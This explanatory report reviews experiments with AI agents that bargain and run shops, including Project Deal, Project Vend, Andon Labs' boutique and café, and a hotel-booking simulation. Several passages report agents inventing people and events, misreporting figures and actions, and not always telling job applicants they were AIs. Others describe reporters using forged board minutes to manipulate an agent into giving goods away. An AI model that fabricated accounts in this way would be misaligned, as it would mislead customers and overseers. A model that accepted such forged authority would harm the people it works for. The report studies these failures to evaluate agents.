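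Anthropic compared the number of deals each person's agent closed in the two mixed markets. Someone who had Haiku in one and Opus in the other had the same belongings, minimum prices and instructions in both, so these can't explain why their agent closed more deals in one of them.

Anthropic compared the prices that Opus and Haiku agents got for the same items. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it for $35. The folding bike went to the same buyer both times, for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Most differences were much smaller. Across the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets with a different model selling each time, Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item.

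Anthropic also used all 782 deals from the four markets to estimate the effects of the buyer's and the seller's model together. The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were really equal. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from Anthropic's estimates and p-values.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value | Approximate range |
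|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

### How much the stronger model was worth

The average advantage of about $2.50 was about 12% to 13% of the mean price, $20.05. It was about a fifth of the median price, $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison because a few expensive items pull up the average advantage too. The ranges are wide, so the true advantage could be well under a dollar or as much as $5.

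Better bargaining moved money from one colleague to another. The estimates also imply that if buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, their advantages nearly cancel, and the price changes by only 23 cents ($2.68 − $2.45). Each person would have a reason to pay for the stronger model, but prices would barely change if everyone did.

The extra deals are harder to value. Each deal involves two people, so 186 deals among 69 people is about 5.4 per person, and two more deals each is a large increase. But an average seller listed about eight items, and a 6.6-point higher chance of selling each one adds only about half a deal. If Anthropic's count includes both purchases and sales, most of the extra deals must have been purchases. More purchases aren't necessarily a benefit, since in the real market an Opus agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

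Some of the extra deals may also have replaced deals that Haiku users would have made, since an item can only be sold once. The experiment therefore doesn't show that giving everyone Opus would increase trade by two deals per person.

Anthropic also warns that completed deals are not a random sample. If Opus agents found better opportunities, the price comparison might overstate the model's effect. For example, an Opus agent might sell a lamp for more because it found a keener buyer, so the owner's gain would come from searching rather than haggling. Missing deals can also hide an advantage. If the lamp's owner won't accept less than $20, an Opus agent might sell it for $22 while a Haiku agent gets no offer above $18. The lamp would then go unsold in one market and drop out of the comparison.

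Anthropic reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap can easily mislead, because it is over twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model. The raw averages cover different goods, and Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive ones. Another possible explanation is that Opus was especially good at bargaining with Haiku.

### The same pattern in simulated bargaining

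An earlier simulation also found that stronger models get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), two agents bargain for up to 30 rounds over an electronic device, a vehicle or a house. Both know the retail price, but only the seller knows the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o estimated for each product. The researchers tested nine models as both buyers and sellers.

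The strong model was DeepSeek-R1. When it bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. This table shows the results when a weaker model took one of the roles.

| Weaker model | Discount it gave as seller | Discount it got as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 5.1% |

Buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more than in the matched pairing, and sellers with a weak agent received 7% to 14% less. Zhu and colleagues call the sellers' loss lost profit, but it is lost revenue, so profit must have fallen by a larger percentage. If an item cost the seller $75 and its price fell by 14%, from $94 to $81, the profit would fall from $19 to $6.

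These figures cover only the 39 cases that every pair of models completed, so they have the same weakness as Project Deal's prices. They also partly compare old models with newer ones. A separate test gives better evidence about the effect of model size, because it used six models from the same family, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

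In the simulation, the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. In Project Deal the two effects were about equal, possibly because the simulated products had a published retail price that a competent seller could defend, whereas nobody knew the proper price of a used folding bike.

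A stronger model also wasn't better in every way. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but completed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 earned the most as a seller, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5, because it got good prices and made a reasonable number of sales.

Zhu and colleagues also found failures that a customer would easily notice. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget in about 12% of cases. Some agents paid more than the retail price after revealing how much they could spend, because sellers then based their offers on the budget. Rowan's agent revealed its whole budget in its first message and still bargained the price down by $10. One transcript can't show whether it would have paid less if it hadn't revealed its budget.

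### What the participants noticed

Anthropic surveyed the employees after showing them what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents.

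These averages can't show that people failed to notice unfair deals. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, an advantage for Opus would push ratings toward 1 when it sold and toward 7 when it bought. The two effects could cancel out and leave an average near 4. Comparing the ratings of Opus-to-Haiku sales with those of Haiku-to-Opus sales would be more informative.

The employees also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus set higher and 11 the Haiku set. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345), so the result doesn't show that people preferred the outcomes Opus got them.

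But it doesn't show that they had no preference either. The observed share, 61%, is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer their Opus results for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if 65% of people really preferred their Opus results, a sample of 28 would include 20 or more of them only about 30% of the time.

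Satisfaction ratings have the same problem. Opus users rated their deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale. That gap could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a true gap of about 0.7 points. Anthropic's claim that the inequality was "imperceptible to the participants" is therefore too strong.

There are other reasons to expect people to miss such a difference. Someone who made five trades with Haiku as her agent would lose about $13, and she would probably care more about whether she liked what she bought. The employees could also see the prices their belongings had fetched in the other markets, which an ordinary customer can't do. If her agent sells a ruby for $35, she can't know that another agent would have got $65.

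### Whether instructions matter

Some participants wanted a tough negotiator, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another worried about his reputation with his co-workers and asked for an agent that wouldn't haggle. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and classify each person's instructions as aggressive or not.

Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling an item. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and could easily have been due to chance. Buyers with aggressive agents paid 56 cents more, which was also not a significant difference.

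Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the estimate for aggressive buyers is very imprecise. Its p-value of 0.778 implies that they could have paid anywhere from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did without the experiment detecting it. Anthropic also didn't assign instructions at random, so people who asked for an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways, as their higher asking prices suggest.

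Anthropic acknowledges that the result is in some tension with *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025). In that experiment, participants wrote instructions for agents bargaining over a used 2020 Toyota Camry, one set for the buyer and one for the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and earned a larger bonus if their agents got better deals.

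The results depended on who had written the agent's instructions, not only on the randomness of the model. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and a numerical summary of the text they wrote explained 63%. The second figure may be too high, since a summary made of many numbers can also fit random noise. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, gender and personality helped predict the outcomes even though the agents had no information about them, and some patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people.

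Imas and colleagues also report that better models made little difference, the opposite of Project Deal's result. The tasks may explain the conflict. When two agents have to settle the price of one car, even a mediocre model can follow a carefully tested strategy that specifies what to offer at each step. An agent in Project Deal had only a short interview to work from and had to find trading partners among hundreds of listings, so more depended on its own judgement.

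The two experiments also differ in that Anthropic tested whether aggressive instructions helped, while Imas and colleagues tested whether any differences between people's instructions mattered. Both results can be true if aggression is a poor strategy. An open competition in February 2025, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), suggests that it is. People from around the world wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones, according to MIT Sloan, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would win.

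### A second market, for books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) repeated the idea with more control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then bargained with one another to find everyone a book they would enjoy.

Each person also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic measure how well the agent understood its principal. The agent put two books in the same order as the person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. The agents traded well with the information they had, but the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about their principals' tastes. Better bargaining wouldn't have stopped one agent from buying a snowboard that its principal already had, since the agent apparently didn't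 know about the first one.

Anthropic then reran every book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The repetition makes this better evidence than Project Deal, which had only two mixed markets. But Anthropic varied the instructions itself, so people who write and test their own strategies, as in the Camry experiment, might still do much better than others.

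### A friendly market

Anthropic ran both of its markets with its own employees, and no study appears to have repeated either one with the public. People who work for an AI company probably know more about instructing an agent than most customers do, and they may also be more enthusiastic about the results. In Project Deal, 46% said they would pay for such a service. The employees also knew they would see their trading partners at work the next day, which gave them a reason to be generous.

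The stakes were low, and nobody was trying to cheat. Sellers in other markets might hide defects, plant instructions in their listings or design their messages to exploit a particular model. A weaker agent could lose far more to such a seller than it did to a colleague's agent, so Project Deal may understate the disadvantage of having a weaker agent. Even here, some agents said things that weren't true. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent explained its late reply with an invented story about moving house. Anthropic suspects that it was imitating a person chatting online.

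All the agents were versions of Claude, which may have made them unusually friendly to each other. When one agent said it was buying 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself, the seller's agent expressed delight that the balls were going to "a fellow Claude". Agents from competing companies might bargain differently.

Anthropic sells both Opus and Haiku, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the larger model gets better deals. But it also reported the estimates that weren't statistically significant, and random assignment makes it harder for researchers' hopes to influence the result. An independent replication with models from several developers would still be more convincing.

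Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). A supplier that relied on a weaker agent could lose much more than a few dollars per deal, but it would also have more reason to check the terms before agreeing than an employee selling a used bike.

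## Real shops run by language models: Project Vend and its successors

The agents in Project Deal bargained only with one another. In Project Vend, which Anthropic started in the same San Francisco office earlier in 2025, a Claude agent ran a small shop for employees, who could message it all day and often tried to trick it. Anthropic built the shop with Andon Labs, the company behind the Vending-Bench simulations. In 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a boutique and a café. Most of these businesses have lost money, often through mistakes that agents had little chance to make when running a simulated vending machine.

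### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

In spring 2025, the shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had to make profits by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the part of its system prompt that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

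Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. People did the physical work. Claudius emailed Andon Labs when the fridge needed restocking, and Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

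The shop lost money over about a month. In Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value, the steepest drop came when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, which it then offered for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost.

Discounts also hurt the business. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. That discount causes a loss on anything marked up by less than a third. For example, a drink that costs the shop $2.00 and normally sells for $2.50 brings in only $1.88. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also gave away items, including a tungsten cube.

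Claudius also made mistakes unrelated to generosity. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that it had no body, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. It went back to work after its notes recorded a meeting, also invented, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke.

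Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. It probably got worse partly because an agent's own messages become part of the history it reads later, so the agent can treat something it made up earlier as fact and build on it.

Anthropic suspected that Claudius gave in to customers because its developers had trained it to be a helpful assistant. The company also blamed missing tools and weak instructions, and it expected better scaffolding to fix many of the problems.

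### Seven machines and a happy hour

Other models had similar trouble. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by agents using six models in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had over 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened.

In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked to buy 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent first misread this as $1,000 of credit. He told it to redo the sum because each credit was worth $50, and it agreed that he would get $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, so he ended up with almost $49,000 of credit without paying anything.

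Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, but the agent had only promised future goods, and it later cancelled the orders from that happy hour after someone asked whether the offer was financially viable. Andon Labs found that, in general, reminding agents of their profit goal helped counterbalance the stream of customer requests. These agents could often recognise a bad deal when someone asked them to reconsider it, but they rarely did so on their own.

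Trying to please customers also led agents to make false statements. A customer asked an agent running on GPT-OSS-20B who made sure its prices were fair, and it described a pricing team of four. When he asked for their names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, and then made up four.

### Phase two: looking up the price first

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

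Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could send payment links and collect the money before ordering. It still needed a person's approval to make purchases.

Anthropic says one of the most effective improvements was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a newly requested product before quoting either to the customer. Its prices became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic.

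This kind of check helps because it introduces a fact that the customer can't influence. In phase one, Claudius could price a cube with little to go on except how much people wanted one. Once it had the supplier's price, it no longer had to rely on judgement alone to resist the customer's enthusiasm. A fixed procedure also doesn't depend on a colleague noticing a problem, as the reminders at Andon Labs' other machines did.

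It is uncertain how much of the recovery came from procedures, because Anthropic kept changing the model, the prompts, the tools and the number of agents over the same months. The employees who were Claudius's customers had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals.

### A chief executive with the same blind spots

Anthropic also added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", to act as Claudius's chief executive. Seymour set targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

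Without the dollar amounts, these figures don't show whether Seymour saved the shop any money. For example, cutting the number of $2.50 discounts from 100 to 20 would save $200, but a rise in $10 refunds from 10 to 30 over the same period would cancel that saving. Some of the refunds may have been owed to customers whose orders went wrong, and some of the lenient requests may have been reasonable. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

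Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, which Anthropic thinks is why it shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. A second reviewer is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each let through 30% of bad requests, 9% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, and 30% when their mistakes are identical. Two copies of a model with different instructions will fall somewhere in between. Seymour's refusals suggest that its instructions made some difference, but it had the same training as Claudius, judged the same customers, and often relied on Claudius's account of what they wanted.

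Its numbers weren't reliable either. In one message, it set a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which was about $64 too low.

Some nights the two agents also congratulated each other for hours in messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped these chats with firmer prompts. Andon Labs' August report describes a similar escalation in a chief-executive agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. Customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could issue, and the staff didn't respond for a while. The agent began writing about a "nuclear payment" apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. In both cases the agents were reading and adding to their own increasingly dramatic text, with no person around to interrupt.

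A third agent, "Clothius", was more successful. It designed and ordered custom merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks it helped partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

### Onions and an election

Two episodes from phase two show how easily an employee could still lead the agents into a bad decision. In the first, an engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour called the idea "brilliant" and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions himself, and he and the shop would settle any difference from the agreed price. If onions cost $0.80 in January, the shop would owe him 400 × $0.15 = $60, and if they cost $0.50, he would owe the shop $60.

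The Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts. Neither agent realized this until another employee told them, and Seymour then cancelled the deal. Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know about this law either. The more basic mistake was commercial, since the shop's only reason to bet on the price of onions was that a customer had suggested it.

The second episode began as a vote on what to call the chief-executive agent. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then told Claudius that everyone in their part of the company had voted for that name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. When the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to give the post back to Seymour.

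Claudius could count votes only by reading what people told it. A form that recorded one vote per employee would have prevented the false count, but Claudius could still have confused a vote on a name with a vote on who was in charge.

### Reporters at the Wall Street Journal

By late 2025, attempts at Anthropic to fool Claudius had slowed, so the company lent a machine to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. The journalists tried the setups from both phases. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that the agent declared everything in the machine free and ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish, and that the team ended the trial after three weeks.

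The reporters got free goods by giving the agent reasons not to charge. Joanna Stern, the *Journal* columnist who led the trial, described how one colleague told Claudius it was breaking a company rule and had to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Seymour then took charge in phase two, and for a time Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. But another reporter produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never happened, in which the board supposedly suspended Seymour's powers. The agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

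The supervisor could resist ordinary haggling but not a false claim about who had authority over it. It could judge the documents only by reading them, and a language model can produce convincing meeting minutes in seconds. A checkout program that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the giveaway whatever the agents decided. Anthropic had deliberately not added new defences against manipulation in phase two.

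A later, slightly different test went better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break an Andon Labs agent called Vendo before a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects, and rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. It may have objected to the request itself rather than spotted the forgery, since it had refused other questionable goods without a letter. Vendo then lost track of several orders when dozens arrived at once, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

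### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock of books, candles, games and prints, set the prices and opening hours, hired painters to decorate the shop and interviewed staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and writes to the employees on Slack.

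Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a total of $270,000, which is well over Luna's whole budget. The two full-time workers Luna chose are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

Early on, Luna ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna also scheduled too few staff for the busy weekend hours until the team discussed the problem with it. In job interviews, it didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it deserves less weight than the newspaper reports.

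By late April, the shop had lost about $13,000, according to the Ukrainian site Bzh.life's summary of the Bloomberg report. Part of the loss was probably the cost of opening. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $247 a day. If Luna meant sales, the remaining half or so would have to cover the stock and the wages of two full-time workers, which seems unlikely.

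KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this was unlikely. In mid-August, after four months, the shop had still not made a profit, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

The dismissal in Stan's title is better evidence of the agent's poor memory than of its harshness. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and gave the employee only warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably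 have fired the worker much sooner.

Claudius showed the same weakness when it abolished its discounts and offered them again within days. Storing a rule is not enough if the agent doesn't look it up when it applies. In phase two, Anthropic's prompts made Claudius consult its research tools before every quote. Luna apparently had nothing similar to make it check the attendance policy when an employee was late.

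Luna's results are a poor measure of how well an agent can sell. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) includes the remark "We're not pushing sales", which suggests that profit isn't everyone's priority there. Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. The publicity also brings in curious visitors who wouldn't go to an ordinary boutique selling the same candles.

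### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, staffed by human baristas. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires staff and manages supplies. By May, the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of food and drink, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, according to an Associated Press report on PBS. Setting up a café is expensive, and these figures don't separate one-off costs from running costs.

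Ordering was the main problem. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. PC Gamer reports that it sometimes ordered too much bread and sometimes forgot to order any.

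A barista avoids most of these mistakes by being in the kitchen. Mona has only the information that someone has put into text or an image, and nobody thinks to tell a manager that there is no stove. The bread is a different problem. It has to be ordered regularly and at the right time, which an agent working from messages and notes can easily miss. The café in Sweden passed a labour inspection, according to Lichtenberg, so Mona met at least some formal requirements while failing at an everyday task.

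### The same job in simulation and in an office

Anthropic describes Project Vend's office shop as the next step after the Vending-Bench simulation. Comparing the two is a rare chance to see whether results from a simulated business carry over to a real one. The comparison is only approximate, as this table of the single-machine simulation and the office shops shows.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
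|---|---|---|
| Customers | A program that buys according to price, weather and season, plus complaints and refund demands | Colleagues who haggle, place odd orders and try to trick the agent |
| Suppliers | Simulated, some of them dishonest | Andon Labs in phase one, real suppliers later |
| Goal in the prompt | The final bank balance and nothing else | Profit, without going bankrupt |
| Human help | None | Restocking, approval of purchases, rescue from bad deals |
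| Repetition | Five runs of the same year | One continuous history, with frequent changes to the setup |

The simulation did not show how much harm friendly customers could do. Its hostile characters were mostly suppliers, while the real office shops' most expensive mistakes came from agreeing with customers. Simulated customers could demand refunds, but they couldn't argue at length that the agent's prices were unfair or forge the minutes of a board meeting.

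The errors went in opposite directions. In the simulated year, Claude Opus 4.7 denied refunds to save money. In the office, Claudius and Seymour were far too easy to exploit and gave away too much. Someone who had seen only the simulation might have worried that the office agents would be greedy.

This contrast has several possible causes. The models in the office were older, and later training may have made Claude better at pursuing a goal and worse at treating customers well. The simulation's prompt also put more weight on money. Finally, a real colleague on Slack may be harder to refuse than a customer the model believes is simulated. Testing this last explanation would require the same model and the same prompt in both settings, and no published comparison meets both conditions.

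Other weaknesses appeared in both the simulation and the real shops. Opus 4.8 seemed to forget things in the simulation when its working memory filled up, and Luna forgot its own attendance policy. Opus 4.8 also left its simulated machine half empty, while Mona forgot the bread. Simulations probably reveal problems with an agent's own memory and planning better than problems that depend on what customers do.

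The office results don't measure unaided performance either. People approved purchases and cancelled bad deals, which made the agents look better than they were. Employees also tried to trick the agents, several times a day at some of Andon Labs' machines, which made the agents look worse than they would in an ordinary workplace. Andon Labs accepts some loss of realism in return for more thorough testing. We don't know whether the help or the tricks had the larger effect.

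Andon Labs also used lessons from its real vending machines to design Vending-Bench 2, a new version of its simulation that adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Scores on this version may therefore predict real shopkeeping better than scores on the original, but this needs to be tested on new shops, because the designers already knew about the problems in the old ones.

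Petersson told *Fortune* in June 2026 that the vending machine in Anthropic's office was now doing so well that he didn't think humans could do much better. He may be right about the vending machine, since he also said that agents perform best in simple businesses. But no human manager appears to have run the machine, the boutique or the café under the same conditions as the agents. Many new shops lose money in their first months under human owners, so we can't tell from the losses alone how much worse Luna and Mona are than the people they would replace.

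## A hotel-booking simulation re-examined: does a simulated market measure what it claims?

Researchers could roughly compare the simulated vending machine with real shops. Most simulated markets have no real counterpart, so their designers have to look for faults in the simulation itself. Peiying Zhu and Sidi Chang did this with their own work in *When Guardrails Look Effective* (September 2026). They had built a hotel-booking market to test two platform rules meant to protect buyers, and the first version showed large benefits. But the markets with and without the rules also differed in another way, and most of the benefit disappeared when Zhu and Chang removed that difference.

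### How a booking works

One copy of a language model acts for a guest and another acts for the hotel. The program gives the guest private values for features such as breakfast, a quiet room and late checkout. It also gives her firm requirements, a spending limit and an outside option, which is what she would gain by booking elsewhere. The hotel's agent has two rounds of questions and then offers a base package, which the guest must take whole, and separately priced extras. Ordinary code, rather than the guest's model, then makes the purchase, using a fixed formula to pick the best combination for her, or nothing if her outside option is better.

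If V is the value of the features the guest gets, C is their cost to the hotel, p is the price and o is her outside option, then

buyer's surplus = V − p − o

seller's profit = p − C

welfare = V − C − o

The price cancels out of welfare, as it did with the lamp, so a rule can raise welfare only by changing how many bookings go through or which features guests get.

The information rule blocks questions and answers about the guest's budget, urgency and alternatives, though the hotel can still ask what she needs. The conduct rule limits the base package to essentials and makes everything else an optional extra. Zhu and Chang tested the rules on 30 invented guests, using three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model.

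### The effect of the offer form

This table shows how much the two rules together changed average welfare per guest.

| Model size (parameters) | First version | Corrected version | 95% interval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to +23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to +56.6 |

In the first version, a hotel agent without rules could offer only one package at one price. An agent under the rules filled in a form with a base package and optional extras, and the program then chose the best set of extras for the guest. If a guest wants a quiet room and the agent adds a breakfast she has no use for, she can drop the breakfast when it is an optional extra, but with the single-package form she has to pay for it or decline the offer. In the corrected version, every agent used the form with extras and every guest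 chose in the same way.

A real platform could require hotels to use the better form, and guests might well benefit. But that benefit would come from the form rather than from the rules Zhu and Chang had credited.

In the corrected version, the rules seem to have done harm with the 3-billion-parameter model. Zhu and Chang don't draw that conclusion, because the direction of the effect changes with model size and each guest had only one conversation per condition.

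### Four guests, asked again

The gain that remained, 23.8 with the largest model, came mostly from extra bookings. With both rules, 27 of the 30 guests booked a room, compared with 23 without them. Neither rule helped by itself.

Zhu and Chang then picked the four guests with the largest gains, which were 251, 191, 270 and 204, an average of 229. These four account for more than the whole effect, since the other 26 guests must have lost an average of about 8. When the researchers held three new conversations with each of the four guests in each condition, the gains were 83.7, −68.3, 0 and 135, an average of 37.6.

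Some of this fall was predictable. When the four best results are picked out of 30, some will be partly due to luck that can't be counted on when the test is repeated, a problem known as the winner's curse. The repeats also give an idea of how much luck was involved. About half of the variation in this test was between conversations with the same guest under the same rules, even though the researchers had set the model's randomness low. Whether the rules were present accounted for about 5%.

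The test was also too small to confirm a real effect. Zhu and Chang estimate that a test with four guests could reliably detect only an average gain of about 181 or more. Their significance test gave a p-value of 0.50, but with four guests it couldn't have gone below 0.125 even if all four had gained.

### Telling the seller to want more profit

Rules against exploitation can only help if the seller tries to exploit someone. To check this, Zhu and Chang gave the hotel's agent three different instructions. The agent earned 25.8 on average when told to be compliant, 57.5 with the standard "self-interested" instruction, and only 33.8 under explicit pressure to make a profit.

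The pressured agent behaved more like a profit-seeker in conversation. Over six conversations, it asked about five questions aimed at finding out how much it could charge, while the standard agent asked about one. It apparently couldn't use the answers to increase its profit. But there were only six conversations per instruction, and one or two lost bookings could explain the total profit difference of 142.

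Other researchers have had trouble steering agents with written descriptions. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) reports a pilot study of simulated traders in which extreme personality profiles often overrode the market's signals and led to irrational trades. The paper proposes a simulator in which the language model doesn't make the trading decisions, so the researchers had a reason to look for this failure.

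Larger models given numerical incentives seem to do better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They gave the agents numbers for how costly delay would be to each side. These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how the agents split the gains. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. A hotel agent running on a stronger model might therefore pass the test that Qwen2.5 failed.

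### Two scripted sellers

Zhu and Chang also replaced the hotel's agent with two simple programs, so that they knew the seller's exact objective. One program always makes the most profitable offer. The other forces into the base package up to two extras that cost the hotel more than they are worth to the guest. The table gives averages over 60 guests, calculated from the changes that Zhu and Chang report.

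| Seller | Buyers' surplus | Seller's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising, no rules | 0 | 169.1 | 169.1 |
| Forces unwanted extras, no rules | 0 | 125.9 | 125.9 |
| Either seller, both rules | 44.0 | 100.6 | 144.6 |

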